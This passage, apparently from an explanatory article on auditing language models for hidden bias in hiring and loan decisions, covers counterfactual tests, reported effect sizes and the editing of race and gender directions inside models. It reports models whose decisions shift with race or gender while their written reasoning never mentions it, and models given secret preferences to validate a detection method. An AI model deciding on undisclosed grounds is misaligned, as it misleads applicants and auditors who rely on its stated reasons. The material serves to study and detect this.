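A feature marked with a dash in the table may still have influenced decisions. When the researchers tested English proficiency in hiring separately, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79 percent of its answers, so it did not count as hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast had no uncited effects in admissions, largely because it discussed race openly. In one answer it inferred from an applicant's first name that she probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, and counted this in her favor. If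 a lender's model wrote "refused because she is a woman" in every relevant case, this search would not list sex. An auditor looking for inadmissible features should therefore keep the features that steps 4 and 6 discard.

### How far to trust the list

To check the method, the researchers took 20 features from the loan task and instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor first one side of each and then the other, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences (85 percent) and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of the preference.

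A real audit is harder than this check because the effects are usually smaller. The hidden instructions told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, whereas the natural effects averaged 3.4 points. The 20 features also came from the software's own list, so the check could not test whether the first step misses important features.

The 30 percent rule also has a weakness, because some flips happen by chance, and in those the feature had no influence for the model to cite. For religion in the loan task, the reported figures imply that about 350 of 2,500 pairs flipped, but flips toward the minority religion outnumbered the others by only about 90. Claude cited religion in 12.4 percent of the flipped cases, or roughly 43. If all of these were among the 90, Claude disclosed religion's influence in almost half the cases where it mattered. The janitor's case is much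 clearer, because two or three citations are very few whether or not chance flips are counted.

The strict thresholds that Arcuschin and colleagues use tend to exaggerate the effects their search reports, because a small effect is more likely to pass when chance has enlarged it. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the thresholds suppress borderline findings, but this means only that the search misses features, not that it underestimates the effects it reports. A third of the 95 percent confidence intervals include zero, but this overstates the uncertainty. The method used to calculate the intervals treats the two versions of an application as unrelated samples, which makes the intervals too wide.

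Some confounds also got past the filter. In the published example for formal writing, the casual applicant wants $73,937 to "take a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants it so that "my family and me" can recharge. The two versions therefore differ in whether they mention a family as well as in formality.

The results vary between runs as well. In five runs of the loan task on one model, the search found an effect of gender in all five, of formal writing in four and of minority ethnicity in two. In a separate hiring check on the same model, five features that had not reached significance, such as willingness to relocate, changed the acceptance rate by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Four features that had reached significance, including race and gender, changed it by 0.2 to 2.6 points. An auditor should therefore treat the listed features as candidates and test each one again on new cases, with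 the placebo edits and repeated runs required for any language model.

### Realistic prompts and a college as a cue

An audit can also miss a feature because its test prompts are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate. Four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, even though the prompt still told the model not to discriminate.

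Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers removed the passages in Meta's text that praise diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gaps.

Written reasoning changed the results unpredictably. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned under a prompt to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An older Claude model replaced Sonnet 4 in that test because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning from biased conditions. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or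 gender, and found no acknowledgment of either in its reasoning.

Removing names did not solve the problem. The researchers added one line to anonymous résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of one of four colleges. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory are in the same cities and have mostly white students. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, which shows that they relied on the added line. But colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so the test alone cannot establish that race was the reason.

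### Editing race and gender inside the model

To investigate the cause, Karvonen and Marks changed the four open-weight models instead of the résumés. Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. They collected activations from a separate set of invented decision scenarios that signaled a person's race or gender. They then subtracted the average activation for one group from the average for the other to get a direction that corresponds roughly to race or to gender. Finally, they scaled this direction by how much each number normally varies and gave it a length of 1.

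Let v be an activation, u the direction and b the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edited activation is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the activation's position along the direction. For example, with only two numbers per activation, suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (3, 4). Then v · u is 5. If one group's average position is 5 and the other's is 1, b is 3, so the edit subtracts 2u and leaves (1.8, 2.4), which is at position 3. Every activation ends up at the midpoint, and anything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers made this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word.

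The edits cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. They also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In prompts that had shown little bias before the edits, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edits did not work simply by breaking the models.

The edits also shrank the gap between colleges. If the models had preferred Howard to Georgetown for its academic focus, removing a race direction learned from other cues should have made little difference. This is good evidence that the college line affected decisions largely through what the models associate with race, which a paired test cannot establish.

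The average difference between the groups' activations may also include associations with class or region. The researchers edited race and gender together, so the result does not show the effect of each, and the name Morehouse signals gender as well as race because it is a men's college. An auditor who repeats the experiment should edit each direction separately, and also edit an unrelated direction by a similar amount to check whether any disturbance of that size would close the gap. After each edit, the auditor should count how many decisions flip each way as well as measure the average gap. The experiment requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as a service rarely give.

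### Why audits in 2026 found smaller gaps

Several audits of newer models have found little or nothing. These audits differ from the earlier studies in so many ways that their results do not contradict the earlier findings.

| Audit | Models | Job details in the prompt | Reasoning before the answer | Answer | Largest racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | 2024 and 2025 | Company culture, sometimes a top 10% rule | Both ways | Yes or no | 12 points, favoring Black candidates |
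| Arcuschin and colleagues, hiring | 2025 | One job at Meta | Yes | Yes or no | 5.1 points, favoring Black candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | May 2023 to April 2026 | Company, job title and place | No | Yes or no | 3.0 points, favoring Black candidates |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | Job description and scoring rules | Yes | Seven ratings, combined into a score | None significant |

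*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the best evidence on how models have changed over time. The researchers sent 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications, each pair differing only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored white candidates by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black candidates, which matches the direction of the earlier findings, and four showed no significant gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender, which suggests that newer training may have removed the preference in some models. But the researchers switched off its reasoning and gave it no description of the company's culture, so it was not tested under the conditions that produced the largest gaps in 2025.

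*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on 572 résumés. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly with gender, ethnicity or origin. However, rerunning the same résumés typically replaced 30 percent of the top five candidates for GPT-6 Luna and 18 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, which is enough noise to hide a small effect. The study also tested JEV, a specialized model that returns probabilities instead of text. JEV's shortlists changed by only 3 percent between runs, and the researchers could detect effects of about a tenth of a point on its 100-point scale. The largest effect was 0.37 points. Asking a model to rate seven set criteria and combining the ratings with a fixed formula may also leave less room for bias than asking for a single verdict.

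A clear job description might matter for the same reason. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no average difference between groups when the model can match candidates against a clear job description. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts usually lacked one.

The direction of a bias can even reverse when the model is asked for a different kind of answer. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries, and all five gave the male version of a résumé 1 to 3 percent more on average. The versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior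 expert. A company that uses one model both to choose whom to interview and to suggest pay should audit the two tasks separately.

Answer formats can also create gaps between groups that are unrelated to the applicants. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine models choose between two résumés, and one group's selection rate was 39% of the other's. The paper attributes this gap to the position and format of the résumés rather than to bias.

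To find out which difference matters, someone would have to test a current model on the same résumés and change one condition at a time, starting with the company description and the top 10 percent rule.

### When an unmentioned influence is improper

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of a feature on decisions, and leave others to judge whether the effect is wrong. A model may omit a good reason from its answer, such as a loan application being complete, or openly state a bad one, such as the applicant's race. The auditor therefore has to decide whether a feature is admissible without relying on whether the model mentioned it.

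Spanish ability would be a sensible criterion for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but the job in the study did not require it. The researchers tested other languages on four models, with 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0. The effect of Mandarin ranged from zero to 5.5. These results suggest that the models responded partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies and not only to the skill, but none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The explanation is plausible, because *Beyond the Name* cites research in which models inferred ethnicity from anonymous résumés mainly through the languages listed.

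The lender faces a similar question about formal English, which might predict repayment or might mostly indicate education and country of birth. As with postcode, the auditor can test both possibilities, but somebody still has to decide whether the lender may use formal English.

Even an admissible influence can cause trouble if the model leaves it out of its answer. Suppose a lender must give reasons for a refusal and copies them from the model's answer. An applicant refused partly for her casual tone might read that her credit score was too low. She could spend a year improving her score and then be refused again because she wrote her letter in the same style.
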